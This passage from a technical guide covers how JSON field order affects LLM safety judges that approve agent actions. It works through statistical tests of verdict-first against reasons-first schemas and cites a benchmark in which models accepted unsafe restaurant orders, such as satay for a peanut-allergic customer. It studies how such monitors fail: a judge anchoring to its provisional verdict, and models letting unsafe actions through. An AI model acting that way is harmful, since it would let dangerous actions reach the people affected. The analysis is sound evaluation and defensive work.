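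0.16 × 0.9 + 0.84 × 0.2 ≈ 31%,

compared with 62% without a provisional verdict. Starting with "unsafe" would raise the chance to about 81%, so the model's overall rate would stay at 62%. But the final verdict would no longer be an independent second look. A model that also tried to avoid contradicting itself would stick to its first verdict even more often.

The risk of anchoring in this layout is inferred, but a team can test for it by reversing the provisional verdict in saved outputs and having the model regenerate everything after it. If the final verdict often follows the change, the team should remove the provisional field. Otherwise, escalating cases where the two verdicts disagree could be useful. The software must act only on the final verdict.

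### What the providers advise

OpenAI's structured outputs guide has examples of both orders. Its maths tutor schema puts the steps before the final answer, while its moderation schema puts the decision, `is_violating`, before `category` and `explanation_if_violating`. The explanation can be null, and its name implies that it is needed only when there is a violation, so if the model misses a violation, the log may not contain an explanation. The guide's tips don't favour either order, but they recommend naming keys clearly, describing the important ones and choosing the structure with evals, which are tests on the developer's own task.

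Anthropic's guide explains how to control field order but doesn't recommend a position for the verdict. It refers developers to the separate thinking blocks if they want to see the model's reasoning. In Google's moderation example, the model may choose between the spam and not-spam forms before it gives a reason.

*Your JSON Schema Is a Prompt*, a developer's blog post about Amazon's Bedrock service, gives stronger advice. It describes putting reasons first as the schema design choice that most improves quality, and cites Castillo's test, which used GPT-4o on puzzles. Its own example is a fraud schema with risk indicators, an analysis, a verdict and a confidence score, in that order, but it reports no test comparing the two orders on fraud.

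The sample code has a flaw that field order can't fix. It blocks a transaction only if the model calls it fraudulent with confidence above 0.8, so it doesn't block one that the model flags with confidence 0.7. Newer Claude models might also refuse to fill in its analysis field, which is meant for step-by-step reasoning.

### How to test the order

The team should first check the model's raw text to confirm the order in which it writes the fields, because a parser may rearrange them. Requesting an order in the prompt isn't enough. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports inconsistent results when LLM judges were told to put the verdict at the end. An instruction elsewhere in the prompt to lead with the conclusion could also undo a reasons-first schema.

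Both orders should then run on the same items, with the same model, settings, field names and descriptions. Castillo did this with two Pydantic classes that differed only in the order of their fields. Alternating the orders, instead of running them in separate weeks, guards against changes in the provider's service. If refused requests go to a fallback model, the team should also record which model answered each request.

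Evaluations should count outputs that can't be parsed separately, because if one field order produces more of them than the other, a formatting problem can look like a difference in judgment. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much model judges' verdicts vary between runs, about 24% of one judge's plain-text verdicts couldn't be parsed. Enforcing a schema with the explanation before the verdict cut this to about zero.

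Suppose a team has 400 past actions and knows whether each one should have run. An escalation counts as a stop, so every decision is either run or stop. Both orders give the right decision on the same 300 actions and the wrong one on the same 58. Only reasons-first is right on another 30, and only verdict-first is right on the remaining 12. Reasons-first scores 330 out of 400 (82.5%) and verdict-first scores 312 (78.0%), so reasons-first is 4.5 percentage points more accurate.

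McNemar's test uses only the 42 actions on which exactly one order was right. If order made no difference, these should split about evenly. The test statistic is

(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 ≈ 7.7,

which gives a p-value of about 0.0055. An exact version of the test, which is safer for small counts, gives about 0.008. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 1.4 to 7.6 points, so the true benefit could be small.

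Running the same order twice shows how much of the disagreement is noise. Suppose a second reasons-first run gets 9 actions right that the first got wrong, and 8 wrong that the first got right. Correctness then changed on 17 actions even though the schema stayed the same, so randomness may explain a good part of the 42. But random changes favor each run equally on average, so randomness alone is unlikely to produce a gap of 18. If the rerun produced a lopsided split, the team should look for some other change before blaming field order.

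The last step is to separate the errors by type. Suppose 100 of the 400 actions were unsafe:

| Error | Verdict first | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action ran (out of 100) | 10 | 18 |
| Safe action stopped (out of 300) | 78 | 52 |
| All errors (out of 400) | 88 | 70 |

These numbers fit the same test result, yet the more accurate order lets through almost twice as many unsafe actions. It avoids 26 needless stops but allows 8 more unsafe actions, so it is better only if an unsafe action is less than 3.25 times (26/8) as bad as a needless stop. That is unlikely for permanent deletions. The difference in unsafe actions comes from only 12 cases (10 that only verdict-first stopped and 2 that only reasons-first stopped, an exact p of about 0.04), so the team would want more unsafe examples before deciding. The team should also report escalations separately, because an order that escalated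 everything would never run an unsafe action.

### A valid schema still needs an independent check

Whichever order wins, a valid object can contain a dangerous decision. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, tested models that turn restaurant requests into orders a computer can place. The benchmark has 300 requests, and the output records a status, the items, the customer's constraints, any question for the customer and the reasons. A model made an unsafe acceptance when it accepted an order that should not go through, for example because it conflicted with an allergy or included an item that wasn't on the menu. These are the results with the schema enforced:

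| Model | Valid objects | Completely correct | Unsafe acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

In one case, a customer with a peanut allergy asked for satay noodles and Gemma accepted the order. Enforcing the schema reduced unsafe acceptances from 13.3% to 8.3% for Llama and from 45.0% to 41.7% for Gemma, the two smallest models. It made no clear difference for the other two.

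The rates in the table also understate the danger on risky requests, because all the unsafe acceptances came from five of the ten categories (150 requests per model). On those requests, the rate was 83% for Gemma and 29% for Qwen. The rate of zero for gpt-oss-120b is encouraging, but if the 150 requests were a random sample, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%.

Li's schema lists the status first and the reasons last. Moving the status after the constraints might have prevented some errors, but Li didn't test another order. Reordering the fields also wouldn't give the system any information about whether an item was on the menu.

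Li recommends using separate software to check every object against the catalogue and the safety policy. If a check fails, the system should stop and ask the customer instead of repairing the customer's order itself.

For the deletion, the software could count the search results and check that the record exists and that the agent has permission to delete it. It should also check that the call about to run is identical to the one the model reviewed. If the search returns two matches and the user hasn't chosen between them, the count alone is enough to block the deletion, even if the model has written "approve" with high confidence. Li also recommends logging each model output with the result of its check, which would give the team real cases for its next order swap.
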